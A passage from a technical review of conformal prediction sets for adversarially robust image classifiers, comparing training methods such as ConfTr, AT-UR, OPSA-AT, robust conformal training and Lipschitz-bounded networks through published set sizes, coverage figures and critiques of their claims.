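| 0.997 | 5 / 10 | 5 | 99.8% | 10 / 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9995 | 10 / 10 | 0 | 100% | 10 / 10 | 0 | 100% |

Raising the sharp model's threshold at first widens the gap in set size between easy and hard images, because hard images have many labels with middling probabilities just outside the set. Once the sets for hard images contain nearly every label, only the sets for easy images can still grow much, so the gap shrinks. It reaches zero when every set contains every label. A moderate certificate can therefore leave sets that still separate easy images from hard ones.

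To reach the ordinary target of 90% coverage, the flat model needs a threshold of 0.95. Its sets then have four labels for easy images and five for hard ones, instead of one and three. The increase is larger for easy images, but this depends on which images the flattening affects. If adversarial training flattened the probabilities only for hard images, the difference in set size between the two groups would grow.

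The example also shows a weakness of SSCV. At the thresholds that reach 90% coverage, the sharp model covers 97% of images with one-label sets and 83% of those with three-label sets, a violation of 0.07. The flat model covers 92% and 90%, a violation of 0.02. The flat model therefore scores better on SSCV, although its set sizes are much less informative about which images are hard.

### Published measurements

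There is very little evidence on whether adversarial training reduces adaptivity. Liu and colleagues and Qian and Xing report average set sizes and overall coverage. Bao and colleagues report SSCV for several adversarially trained models but not for a standard model, so their figures can't show what adversarial training changed. For the results below, they calibrated and tested on clean images with a 90% coverage target. SSCV is in brackets. PGD is plain adversarial training, BETA-AT trains against a different attack, and OPSA-AT, their own method, trains against an attack on set size.

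| Data set | PGD | TRADES | MART | BETA-AT | OPSA-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.15 (0.02) | 1.51 (0.04) | 1.29 (0.10) | 7.06 (0.11) | 1.24 (0.08) |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.93 (0.09) | 8.81 (0.07) | 8.65 (0.06) | 73.65 (0.40) | 8.41 (0.05) |
| mini-ImageNet | 56.63 (0.90) | 10.91 (0.09) | 11.30 (0.07) | 57.57 (0.01) | 17.02 (0.02) |

BETA-AT on mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, has one of the best SSCV values in the table, but it is useless. Its clean accuracy is 1.56%, which is chance level for the 64 classes in that data set's training split. Its sets average 57.57 labels, and randomly chosen sets would need 57.6 to reach 90% coverage. Nearly all its sets are the same size, so they fall into one group with coverage close to 90%, and the violation is almost zero. Plain adversarial training on the same data set has nearly the same average set size but a violation of 0.90,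 which means that none of the sets in some size group contained the true label. That group may contain only a few images.

Among the models that work, violations range from 0.02 to 0.10 and are not consistently related to set size. On CIFAR-10, OPSA-AT has the smallest sets, but its violation is twice that of TRADES. On mini-ImageNet, OPSA-AT has larger sets than TRADES but a much smaller violation. Under a ten-step PGD attack, OPSA-AT again has smaller sets than TRADES on CIFAR-10 (3.24 against 3.96) and a larger violation (0.07 against 0.02), while on CIFAR-100 it has larger sets and a smaller violation.

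These baselines are another reason for caution. The plain adversarially trained model classifies only 48.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 89.8% for the one Liu and colleagues trained. The accuracy tables also give identical figures for OPSA-AT on CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet under all nine conditions reported for both datasets, so at least one of the two columns probably contains a copying error.

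The main comparisons for certified methods likewise use average size and average coverage. RCP1 adds noise only once per input, so part of the variation in its set sizes is random and unrelated to the picture.

Evidence about classes is also indirect. Cresswell cites three studies in which adversarial training widened performance gaps between classes. With one threshold for all classes, wider gaps would probably lower coverage for the classes the model handles worst, but the cited results don't cover prediction sets. Liu and colleagues also tested Fair-AT, a variant meant to even out robustness across classes. Its clean sets were slightly smaller than those of plain adversarial training on all four data sets (5.98 labels against 6.19 on CIFAR-100), with coverage at most about 0.2 points lower. They don't report coverage by class.

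Calibrating each class separately would guarantee class-conditional coverage, but common test sets are too small for it. Liu and colleagues calibrated on a fifth of the test images, which gives 20 per class on CIFAR-100, about six on CUB-200 and between two and three on Caltech-256. A finite threshold at a 90% target needs at least nine calibration images per class, so the label of an average class in the last two data sets would enter every prediction set. Class-conditional coverage is also difficult to measure on these data sets. With about 23 test images per class on CUB-200, the standard error of one class's coverage is around six percentage points.

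## Training objectives that shrink sets under a known attack

Plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART all minimise classification losses that ignore set size. An objective that includes set size might do better, and the idea predates its use against attacks. In *Training conformal predictors*, Colombo and Vovk (2020) chose a classifier for handwritten digits by a conformal criterion instead of its error rate. The criterion was the sum of the p-values of the false labels, where a label's p-value is roughly the share of calibration examples that fit the model at least as badly. The task had two classes and the model had one adjustable parameter, so they could search nearly every setting. The chosen classifier gave better conformal predictions than one chosen for low error.

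### Simulating calibration inside each batch

Deep networks need gradients, and conformal prediction has two steps without useful ones: picking a score from a sorted list, and deciding whether a label is in or out. Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*, replaced both with smooth versions. Their method, conformal training or ConfTr, does the following for each batch:

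1. Split the batch at random into two halves.
2. Compute a threshold τ from the true labels' scores in one half, with a smoothed form of sorting, so that τ varies smoothly with the network's parameters.
3. For each image in the other half, give every label k a soft membership between 0 and 1: m(x, k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(τ − s(x, k))/T)).
4. Add up the memberships to get a soft set size, and take the excess over one label as the size loss: max(0, Σ m(x, k) − 1).
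5. Add a classification loss, in its simplest form 1 − m(x, y), and update the network on the weighted total.

For the unaltered cat photograph from the first section, with HPS, a threshold of 0.82 and T = 0.1, the memberships are 0.98 for cat, 0.67 for dog, 0.35 for fox, 0.21 for wolf and 0.18 for rabbit. The soft size is 2.39, compared with a true size of 2, and the size loss is 1.39. The gradient is strongest for dog and fox, the labels on either side of the threshold.

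After training, the user discards the simulated thresholds and calibrates on held-out data as usual, so the coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the smoothing. Calibrating inside the batch matters for set size. A concurrent method by Bellotti kept the threshold fixed during training, and with HPS it produced larger sets than standard training on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and EMNIST, a data set of handwritten letters.

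Stutz and colleagues used a 99% coverage target and clean images. The table gives average set sizes after standard training and after ConfTr with the classification loss.

| Data set | HPS, standard | HPS, ConfTr | APS, standard | APS, ConfTr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.23 | 2.11 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.05 | 1.67 | 2.36 | 1.72 |
| EMNIST (52 classes) | 2.66 | 2.49 | 4.23 | 2.87 |
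| CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 2.84 | 3.30 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.63 | 10.44 | 16.62 | 12.73 |

ConfTr shrinks the sets most in the APS columns, by 11% to 32%. But on the last three data sets, keeping the standard network and switching from APS to HPS would have shrunk them at least as much. With HPS, the gain from ConfTr on the two CIFAR data sets is 2% to 3%. Stutz and colleagues suggest that the gain is small because they trained only a linear layer on top of a pre-trained network there, so the features could not adapt.

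ConfTr can also lower accuracy, by 2 to 6 percentage points when training starts from scratch, but the sets still shrink. It needs large batches, and training on MNIST with 100 images per batch did not converge. Half of each batch is used for calibration, and 50 examples are too few for a finite threshold at 99% coverage, which requires at least 99.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) later found the benefit unreliable. In *C-Adapter*, they trained a ResNet-18 with different weights on the size loss, at a 90% coverage target. Accuracy fell steadily as the weight rose. On ImageNet, APS sets shrank only marginally, and HPS sets grew at every weight. Their alternative keeps the trained network fixed and adds a small layer that adjusts its outputs without changing the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same. With a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, it cut the average APS set from 9.21 labels to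 2.86. Applied to an adversarially trained network, such a layer could sharpen flat probabilities but could not raise the rank of a true label that the network ranks low.

The most recent successor to ConfTr is the class-adaptive method of Marani and colleagues, from January 2026. ConfTr multiplies the size loss by one weight for all classes, whereas their method learns a weight for each class during training and raises it while that class's sets stay above a target size. On the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, their method gave the rare classes smaller sets and higher coverage than ConfTr. They also describe a variant of ConfTr, Direct Prediction Set Minimization, that learns the threshold by solving a separate optimisation problem instead of estimating it from each batch. They tested their method on standard and long-tailed image recognition and text classification, all without an adversary.

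### An entropy penalty and a weight for middling ranks

Liu and colleagues, whose measurements of TRADES and MART the earlier sections described, built a training method around the two properties they had linked to large sets: flat probabilities and a low rank for the true label. They call it uncertainty-reducing adversarial training, or AT-UR. It keeps the usual ten-step PGD attack on each batch and changes only the loss on the attacked image x̃:

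loss = w(r) · (−log p(y | x̃)) + λ · H(x̃), where H(x̃) = −Σ p(k | x̃) · log p(k | x̃)

H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, and Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.3 after a search on CIFAR-100. The penalty has the same effect as adding 0.3 times the model's own probabilities to the training target, so it rewards confidence in whichever label already has the highest probability, even if that label is wrong. Label smoothing instead adds the same amount for every label, which flattens the output.

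The weight w depends on how far down the model's list the true label sits. With K classes, let r = (rank − 1)/K. Then

w(r) = 1 + 6.24 · r^0.1 · (1 − r)^4

The second term is the density of a Beta distribution with parameters 1.1 and 5. Liu and colleagues also tried other values in place of 5. With 100 classes, an image whose true label ranks first has weight 1. The weight jumps to 4.8 at rank 2, peaks at 4.9 around ranks 3 and 4, and falls to 3.3 at rank 20, 1.4 at rank 50 and almost exactly 1 at rank 80. Liu and colleagues call the images in the middle "promising". Those at the top need no help, and the paper regards those at the bottom as probably hopeless.

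The table gives average set sizes at a 90% target for the penalty and the weighting, tested separately and together, with plain adversarial training as the base.

| Data set | Attack | Plain | Entropy penalty | Beta weighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 3.10 | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 23.79 | 22.05 | 22.64 | 22.53 |
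| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 14.29 | 13.29 | 11.61 | 11.78 |
| Caltech-256 | PGD | 43.20 | 41.42 | 35.39 | 36.17 |
| Caltech-256 | AutoAttack | 23.73 | 21.19 | 18.54 | 18.56 |
| CUB-200 | PGD | 37.37 | 34.77 | 35.25 | 33.10 |
| CUB-200 | AutoAttack | 17.75 | 16.47 | 16.56 | 16.67 |

Beta weighting shrinks the sets most reliably on Caltech-256, by about a fifth under both attacks. On CIFAR-100, it shrinks them by 19% under AutoAttack but only 5% under PGD, which is not much more than the spread between runs. AutoAttack stops once a wrong label is on top, so it probably leaves many true labels just below that label, where the Beta weight is highest. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, there is almost no gain.

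Some of the improvement comes from lower coverage. On Caltech-256 under PGD, coverage was 91.4% for the plain model and 90.2% with Beta weighting. Lower coverage can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also found smaller sets over a wide range of coverage levels on three data sets.

Sets for clean images shrank as well. With Beta weighting, they went from 6.19 to 5.21 labels on CIFAR-100, from 13.89 to 9.84 on Caltech-256 and from 8.45 to 7.40 on CUB-200, while coverage fell by 0.5 to 0.6 points. Since most inputs to a deployed classifier are clean, this reduction may matter more to users than the gains under attack.

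Beta weighting lowered robust accuracy under PGD from 50.2% to 47.5% on CIFAR-10, from 47.5% to 45.4% on Caltech-256, and by less than a percentage point on the other two data sets. The weighting makes a drop likely, because images that the model already classifies correctly count for about a fifth as much as near misses. Liu and colleagues argue that top-label accuracy isn't the relevant measure, because the user of a prediction set doesn't rely on the top label. That argument is weak on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell and the sets under PGD stayed the same size.

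Entropy minimisation helps most when added to TRADES, but its drawbacks are also largest there. Under AutoAttack, it cut the average TRADES set from 22.82 to 15.03 labels on Caltech-256 and from 22.29 to 17.80 on CUB-200. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 69.6% to 57.2% on Caltech-256 and from 58.2% to 45.5% on CUB-200. On CIFAR-100, the average set on clean images grew from 8.17 to 10.04 labels. Anyone who sometimes acts on the top label alone would have to weigh the smaller sets under attack against the lost accuracy.

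### Ablations

In their earlier test, Liu and colleagues used a version of focal loss that weighted each image by the square root of its true label's rank, so images with low-ranked true labels counted most. The square root was the best of the four exponents they tried, but the sets still grew. Liu and colleagues conclude that images of middling difficulty matter more than hard ones. However, if ranks start at zero, as they do in the implementation of the Beta weighting, images whose true label already ranks first get zero weight, so the network stops learning from the images it gets right. The larger sets could come from that as much as from the emphasis on hard images. Label smoothing, which also enlarged the sets, is a better-controlled test of the entropy penalty because it mainly reverses the penalty's direction.

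*Training Uncertainty-Aware Classifiers with Conformalized Deep Learning* (Einbinder, Romano and colleagues, 2022) is a more direct alternative. The method holds out part of the training data and penalises the network when the conformal scores on that part deviate from a uniform distribution. This is because a model with the true probabilities has uniformly distributed APS scores, while an overconfident model has too many near the maximum. The paper reports smaller sets with higher conditional coverage on clean data.

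Liu and colleagues added the same loss to adversarial training on CIFAR-100, holding out 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. All three networks in this comparison started from random weights:

| Training | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 89.8% | 33.43 |
| Plus the uniformity loss of Einbinder and colleagues | 90.4% | 35.32 |
| Plus Beta weighting | 89.8% | 30.18 |

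The uniformity loss did not shrink the sets, although its half-point of extra coverage accounts for some of the difference in size. An uninformative model can also have uniformly distributed scores. A network that gives each of 100 classes a probability of 1% on every image has uniform APS scores and needs 90 labels per set. Overconfidence is probably not the main problem under attack, because large sets there go with probabilities that are too flat.

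The gains from AT-UR mostly persist under the attack that maximises entropy. On CIFAR-100, the entropy penalty cut the plain model's average set size under that attack from 23.82 labels to 21.79, a slightly larger reduction than under PGD. Beta weighting cut it to 22.85, a slightly smaller reduction than under PGD, and when added to TRADES it removed only a tenth of a label.

Stronger attacks are a more serious test. Liu and colleagues trained at a radius of 8/255 on Caltech-256 and then varied the radius of the attack on the calibration and test images:

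| Attack radius | Plain | Entropy penalty | Beta weighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 21.91 | 21.64 | 17.17 | 17.59 |
| 8/255 | 43.20 | 41.42 | 35.39 | 36.17 |
| 12/255 | 78.80 | 76.39 | 79.79 | 74.38 |
| 16/255 | 136.86 | 132.15 | 142.17 | 131.64 |

Their claim that the method is consistently better than the baseline across budgets holds for the entropy penalty and for the combination, but Beta weighting alone gives larger sets than plain adversarial training at 12/255 and 16/255. These differences are smaller than the spread between runs, so the advantage of Beta weighting seems to disappear once the attack exceeds the training radius. This is probably because a stronger attack pushes true labels far down the model's ranking, so the threshold depends on very hard images that Beta weighting had given little weight.

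### The theorem behind the Beta weighting

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that the Beta-weighted loss is an upper bound on the expected set size, so that lowering the loss lowers a ceiling on the sets. In the main text, the inequality is

E[ set size ] ≤ Σ σₖ · ℓₖ, summed over ranks k = 1, …, K

where ℓₖ is the average loss on images whose true label has rank k, and σₖ follows the Beta density at k/(K + 1). Its proof has two steps, and each has a problem.

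The first step bounds the set size by K(1 − α) plus the average rank of the true label, counted up to a cut-off rank. It then drops K(1 − α) on the grounds that training cannot change a constant. Dropping it doesn't change which model minimizes the bound, but what remains may no longer be an upper bound on the set size. On CIFAR-100, the dropped term is 90 labels out of 100 at 90% coverage. Suppose that, in a ten-class problem, a model gives the same ten probabilities to every image, and the true label ranks first on 85% of images and last on the other 15%. The average rank is 2.35, but 90% coverage requires all ten labels on every image, because the probabilities don't distinguish the images the model gets wrong.

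In the second step, they replace the average rank by the weighted loss. This requires the weights

σₖ = 0.6 · γ · ξ · Beta(k/(K + 1))

Here γ must be at least k/ℓₖ at every rank up to the cut-off, and ξ must be large enough that the share of images at rank k never exceeds ξ · (1 − k/(K + 1))⁴. Both constants come from the trained model. Liu and colleagues read off γ = 10 and ξ = 0.5 from plots for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-100, which makes σₖ three times the Beta density. (The appendix also has the normalising constant of the Beta density upside down in two places, but the slips cancel.)

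These values make the bound far too loose to be informative. If the true label ranks k-th, its probability is at most 1/k, so its loss is at least ln k. Replacing ℓₖ with ln k shows that the right-hand side is at least about 750 on a problem with 100 labels.

A loose bound can still be a useful training target if it moves in the right direction, but this one may not. If training halves the loss at every rank, the smallest permissible γ doubles, so the product γ · ℓₖ doesn't change and neither does the bound.

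Unlike the training loss, the sum also leaves out the number of images at each rank. The Beta weighting is meant to move images from, say, rank 30 to rank 3, but such a move affects the bound only through ξ. Since γ and ξ can be as large as necessary, the same argument would justify many other weightings, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge for other Beta parameters. The case for the Beta weighting therefore depends on the experiments.

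### Attacking set size, then training against the attack

AT-UR influences set size through the model's ranking and entropy. Bao and colleagues put set size into the objective itself, for the attacker and the defender alike. Their optimal size attack, OPSA, looks for the permitted change δ that maximises

Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−(f_k(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ))/T)), summed over all labels k

where f_k is the model's raw output for label k and y is the true label. Each term is close to 1 if the label beats the true one and close to 0 if the true one beats it. The sum is thus a smoothed count of the labels that a set must contain before it reaches the true label, which is the true label's rank. An attacker can compute it without knowing the defender's threshold or coverage target. Of the two invented attacks on the cat photograph, the one that pushes the cat to fourth place does better by this measure than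 the one that leaves it in second.

OPSA starts from a random point within the permitted radius and takes ten gradient steps, much like PGD. In Bao and colleagues' tests, it produced the largest sets against nearly every model not trained on OPSA or the related BETA attack, but these sets were never more than about 4% larger than those under PGD. Against a TRADES model on CIFAR-10, the sets averaged 4.02 labels under OPSA, 3.97 under 40-step PGD and 2.66 under AutoAttack.

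A test of the temperature T helps to explain why OPSA and PGD are so close. At T = 0.001, where the sum is nearly an exact count, the attack produced sets of 22 labels on CIFAR-100. The sets grew to 33 labels at T = 1 and stayed at 33.5 from T = 10 upwards. An exact count barely changes when the image changes a little, so it gives the attack no useful gradient. With a large T, each term is almost a straight line, and the sum measures how far the true label's output lies below the average of the others. PGD raises the cross-entropy loss, which is built from the same differences.

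The matching defence, OPSA-AT, combines this attack with conformal training. It begins with a few epochs on clean images and then repeats these steps for each batch:

1. Split the batch into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Run OPSA on every image in the training part.
3. Set τ to the ordinary conformal threshold on the calibration part, using an exact quantile instead of ConfTr's smoothed sorting.
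4. Compute soft memberships m for the attacked images and update the network to keep the true label in the set, the wrong ones out and the total small.

As printed, the classification term in the total loss has the wrong sign, and minimising it would push the true label out of the set. Bao and colleagues say in the text that the term should be maximised. With the sign corrected, the loss on one attacked image is

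(λ − 1) · m(x̃, y) + (λ + 1) · (sum of m(x̃, k) over the wrong labels k)

so the network benefits from including the true label only if the weight λ on set size is below 1. In ConfTr's size loss, by comparison, the first label is free.

The experiments used a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on mini-ImageNet, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, HPS-type scores and a 90% coverage target. The baselines were TRADES, MART, and adversarial training with FGSM, PGD or BETA. The table leaves out the FGSM and BETA models, which mostly had larger prediction sets. APGD, short for Auto-PGD, is a component of AutoAttack.

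| Data set | Attack in calibration and test | PGD-trained | TRADES | MART | OPSA-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 40 steps | 4.47 | 3.97 | 5.19 | 3.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 4.16 | 2.66 | 3.95 | 2.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | OPSA | 4.50 | 4.02 | 5.40 | 3.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, 40 steps | 38.22 | 32.04 | 35.14 | 33.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 33.06 | 13.70 | 13.58 | 13.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | OPSA | 39.23 | 32.30 | 35.38 | 32.07 |
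| mini-ImageNet | PGD, 40 steps | 39.63 | 43.19 | 30.48 | 27.39 |
| mini-ImageNet | APGD, 100 steps | 56.79 | 25.70 | 16.24 | 22.61 |
| mini-ImageNet | OPSA | 40.00 | 44.12 | 30.84 | 27.55 |

On CIFAR-10, OPSA-AT has the smallest sets under all eight attacks and on clean images. In the rows above, its sets are 11% to 23% smaller than those of TRADES. This result does not carry over to datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, OPSA-AT ties with TRADES even under its own attack, with coverage 1.2 points lower, and does worse under plain PGD. On mini-ImageNet, its sets are about 10% smaller than MART's under PGD and OPSA but 39% larger under APGD. Bao and colleagues' claim that OPSA-AT has significantly lower uncertainty than the baselines is therefore too broad.

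Batch size may hold the method back. Bao and colleagues recommend training and calibration parts of five to ten images per class, or 500 to 1,000 for CIFAR-100, but their hardware limited the whole batch to 200. OPSA-AT is also slower than TRADES, taking 1,642 seconds for 100 batches of CIFAR-10 on an Nvidia A100, compared with 321. The exact quantile seems to be a sound choice, since a version with ConfTr's smoothed threshold had slightly larger sets on CIFAR-10 (3.37 labels under OPSA, compared with 3.11).

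Neither paper compares AT-UR with OPSA-AT directly, and Bao and colleagues describe AT-UR but do not include it among their baselines. In the published results, the initial weights seem to matter more than the training objective. Liu and colleagues' plain adversarially trained model, which started from adversarially pre-trained weights, averaged 23.79 labels on CIFAR-100 under 100-step PGD, about ten fewer than OPSA-AT under 40 steps. This comparison is rough because the networks and scores differ, but the gap is much larger than AT-UR's reduction of one or two labels on the same data set under PGD.

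### One threshold for each attack

Bao and colleagues describe OPSA-AT as attack-agnostic, which can only refer to its training. For their tables, they attacked the calibration images with the same attack the test images would face, as Liu and colleagues did. Each row therefore has its own threshold, while a deployed classifier has only one. On CIFAR-10, the OPSA-AT model's prediction sets average 2.36 labels when calibrated with AutoAttack and 3.24 with PGD. The sets calibrated with AutoAttack would probably miss the 90% coverage target against PGD, as would those from Liu and colleagues' models.

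Training against one attack can make a model harder to fool with others, but the coverage guarantee still holds only for the attack used in calibration. Robust conformal training instead adapts ConfTr to the smoothed scores used for certified coverage.

Calibrating on a realistic mixture of clean and attacked images does not solve the problem either. Bao and colleagues point out that the guarantee still holds if an adversary alters a random subset of the calibration and test images, because the calibration and test sets remain exchangeable. However, the guarantee then applies only to average coverage over the mixture. If one input in ten is attacked, a procedure could cover every clean input, miss the true label on every attacked one, and still meet a 90% target exactly.

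## Training the model for certified sets

Training can shrink certified sets in two ways. It can give the true label a better score, so calibration starts from a lower threshold, or it can produce a network with a small limit on how far a permitted change can move a score. The literature review in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) lists three sources for such limits: randomised smoothing, verification software and networks with bounded sensitivity. Training affects set size in all three, but few experiments isolate its effect.

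### Simulating the certificate during training

Robust conformal training (RCT), by Yan and colleagues, is ConfTr with the smoothing and the raised threshold built into each batch:

1. Add noise to every image eight times and average the HPS scores of the copies.
2. Convert the averages to the normal scale with Φ⁻¹.
3. Compute a smoothed threshold from one half of the batch and raise it by ε/σ.
4. Compute soft memberships for the other half against the raised threshold, and minimise ConfTr's size loss and classification loss.

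Training therefore penalizes the network for labels that enter the prediction set only because of the shift, which ConfTr does not account for. Stutz and colleagues recommended the logarithm of the probability as the training score because the probability itself gives gradients that are too weak. RSCP needs a score between 0 and 1, which rules out the logarithm, but Yan and colleagues found that Φ⁻¹ serves the same purpose.

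RCT does not simulate the sampling margin. With eight copies, Hoeffding's margin would be 0.66, and every label would enter every set.

Yan and colleagues also trained only the last linear layer of the network. They took ResNet-110 models that others had trained on noisy images, froze the other layers, and retrained the last one from random weights for 150 epochs. On CIFAR-10 this took about 95 minutes on two V100 GPUs, compared with 50 for ConfTr, and it adds no computation at test time. The table compares average set sizes with and without RCT at radius 0.125, with σ = 0.25 and 256 noisy copies. All four columns use the post-training transformation (PTT).

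| Data set | Score | Certified, PTT | Certified, PTT and RCT | No sampling correction, PTT | No sampling correction, PTT and RCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | HPS | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | APS | 2.69 | 2.82 | 2.20 | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | HPS | 26.06 | 18.30 | 10.78 | 10.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | APS | 21.96 | 20.01 | 12.78 | 12.32 |

The only large certified gain is on CIFAR-100 with HPS, where the sets shrink by 30%. Without the sampling correction, the same network's sets shrink by less than 2%, so nearly all of the gain comes from the sampling margin. RCT did little to reduce the increase in set size caused by the shift, which is what it was designed to do.

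After PTT, a label's smoothed score is roughly the share of noisy copies on which it fits poorly. With 256 copies, a calibrated threshold of 0.60 admits labels with scores up to 0.974, so a wrong label gets in if it fits on only 2.6% of the copies. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 lowers the cut-off to 0.940, which requires a fit on 6%. With 99 wrong labels per image, many probably fall between those two figures. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong labels, and its certified sets were already within about half a label of the uncorrected size, so there were few labels left to remove.

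Some of the gain also comes from avoiding failed calibration splits, in which every set contains all 100 labels. The standard deviation over the 50 splits fell from 15.5 labels to 1.1, which suggests that RCT prevented occasional failures of this kind. If two splits failed without RCT, avoiding them accounts for about three of the eight labels saved.

Doubling the noisy copies to 512 helped more than RCT did (13.60 labels), so RCT is useful mainly when the test-time budget is fixed.

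On CIFAR-10 with HPS, the average set size (2.294) and its standard deviation (0.051) are the same to three decimal places with and without RCT, which is hard to explain if the last layer changed. In separate runs with the Bernstein bound, RCT made the CIFAR-10 sets slightly larger at radius 0.25 (3.41 labels against 3.27) and at 0.5 (5.60 against 5.56).

RCT prepares a model for smoothing better than ConfTr does. In a CIFAR-10 test without PTT or the sampling correction, the original noise-trained network produced HPS sets averaging 2.11 labels. Retraining the last layer with ConfTr raised the average to 3.50, and retraining it with RCT lowered it to 1.93. ConfTr's sets were larger even though its coverage was three points lower. ConfTr optimises the unsmoothed score, so the new layer probably lost some of the old one's ability to classify noisy images. But PTT, which needs no training,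 gave smaller sets than either method, averaging 1.78 labels in the same setting.

### How much the noise-trained network contributes

RCT starts from a network that already handles noise, and most of the benefit of training seems to come from that earlier noise training. The earlier test by Gendler and colleagues, where a network trained on clean images needed 9 of 10 labels, supports this. Results from separate papers do too. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* ran RSCP+ with PTT on a small CIFAR-10 network that had never seen noisy images, and the sets averaged 8.36 labels at radius 0.03 with 1,024 copies. The noise-trained ResNet-110 averaged 2.29 labels at a radius four times as large, with a quarter of the copies. The networks also differ in depth and in σ, so noise training can't explain the whole difference.

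Noise training does not remove the need for sampling, however. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) tried CAS on a noise-trained ResNet-110 with 64 copies, and the prediction set for every CIFAR-10 test image contained all ten labels.

Adversarial training can also be combined with smoothing. In a method Salman and colleagues published in 2019, the attacker looks for a change to the image that fools the prediction averaged over noise, and the network trains on noisy copies of the changed image. This cannot alter the shift, which depends only on ε and σ, but it could lower the threshold by giving the true label a higher average probability near the images. How much that would shrink certified sets is unclear, because Yan and colleagues, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, and Zargarbashi and colleagues took their main CIFAR-10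 measurements on networks trained with plain noise.

### Networks with bounded sensitivity

Smoothing averages a score over noise to limit how fast it can change. A network can instead be built with such a limit, which makes the averaging unnecessary. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For an ordinary deep network, computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard, and the usual shortcut, multiplying the layers' own values of L, gives a bound far too large to be useful.

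Massena and colleagues instead constrain every layer to have a limit of 1, so the whole network has a limit of at most 1. They also keep the layers close to orthogonal, so that each layer mostly rotates its input rather than shrinking it. If the layers shrank their inputs, the network's true limit would be much smaller than 1, and a certificate based on 1 would be looser than necessary. The training loss rewards a margin between classes, set to 0.6 for the CIFAR data sets, which is 20 to 30 times the radii of 0.02 and 0.03 in the experiments.

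Their method, lip-rcp, uses a sigmoid of the raw output f_y(x) for label y:

s(x, y) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−(f_y(x) − b)/T))

where b and T are a fixed offset and temperature. The sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/(4T), so a change of length ε moves the score by at most ε/(4T). A tighter bound applies the limit before the sigmoid. Since f_y can move by at most ε, the lowest score that label y could have anywhere within the radius comes from replacing f_y(x) with f_y(x) + ε.

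In terms of raw outputs, the tighter rule lowers the cut-off for keeping a label. Suppose 90% of clean calibration images give their true label an output of at least 0.50. At radius 0.03, the user keeps every label with an output of at least 0.47. An image with outputs of 0.90 for cat, 0.49 for dog and 0.20 for fox then gets {cat, dog} instead of {cat}. The certificate adds to the set only the labels whose outputs lie just below the original cut-off, whatever the values of b and T.

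A sigmoid score can give smaller certified sets than softmax. Softmax probabilities depend on all the outputs, so a bound has to assume that the adversary raises one output by ε and lowers all the others by ε. On a CIFAR-10 network with 25 million parameters, at radius 0.03, sets averaged 2.38 labels with softmax and 1.72 with sigmoid. Without a certificate, on an ordinary ResNet-50, softmax gave slightly smaller sets (1.09 labels against 1.14).

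The next table gives results for lip-rcp and CAS at a 90% target. CAS used 1,024 noisy copies.

| Data set and network | Method | Radius (ℓ2) | Set size | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, constrained network, 10.7M parameters | lip-rcp | 0.03 | 1.89 | 92.8% | 10 s per run |
| CIFAR-10, same network | CAS | 0.03 | 2.30 | 94.6% | 2,615 s per run |
| ImageNet, constrained network | lip-rcp | 0.02 | 111 | 97.4% | 0.012 s per image |
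| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CAS | 0.02 | 1,000 | 100% | 7.92 s per image |

The CIFAR-10 rows are the fairest comparison in the paper because both methods ran on the same network. There, lip-rcp produced sets 18% smaller than those from CAS, but with 1.8 points less coverage, and ran about 260 times faster. Massena and colleagues did not tune σ for CAS, and they acknowledge that tuning could improve its results.

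The ImageNet comparison is much weaker evidence. The ResNet-50 apparently had standard training, since Massena and colleagues skipped noise training for most of the CAS models to save computation. They also ran CAS on only 500 images because it takes so much computation. Smoothing does far better with a noise-trained network. On a noise-trained ResNet-50, also with 1,024 copies, PTT with the Bernstein bound needed about 10 labels at radius 0.25. That is about a tenth of the labels, at 12 times the radius if both papers measure pixel values on the same scale. The claim that lip-rcp beats the state of the art on ImageNet therefore holds only against the baseline it was tested on.

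The 97.4% coverage suggests why the constrained network's prediction sets are so large. On about 7% of images, the true label's score lies beyond the ordinary cut-off but close enough for an allowance of 0.02 to include it. When scores are clustered this closely around the cut-off, the allowance will include many wrong labels too.

The constraint also lowers accuracy. Massena and colleagues report 72.6% clean accuracy for one constrained CIFAR-10 network, whose ordinary prediction sets already average 2.07 labels. Gendler and colleagues' standard network had 89.9% accuracy and sets of about one label. The constrained networks in the table and in the softmax test must be better than the 72.6% one, since their certified sets are smaller than its ordinary sets, but Massena and colleagues don't report accuracy for them or for the ImageNet network.

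Training the constrained layers took 10% to 20% longer in a small timing test, depending on the batch size. The method has more serious restrictions. Its certificate covers only ℓ2 changes, standard attention layers do not satisfy the constraint, and the user has to train a new network instead of wrapping an existing one.

### Auditing ordinary sets instead of enlarging them

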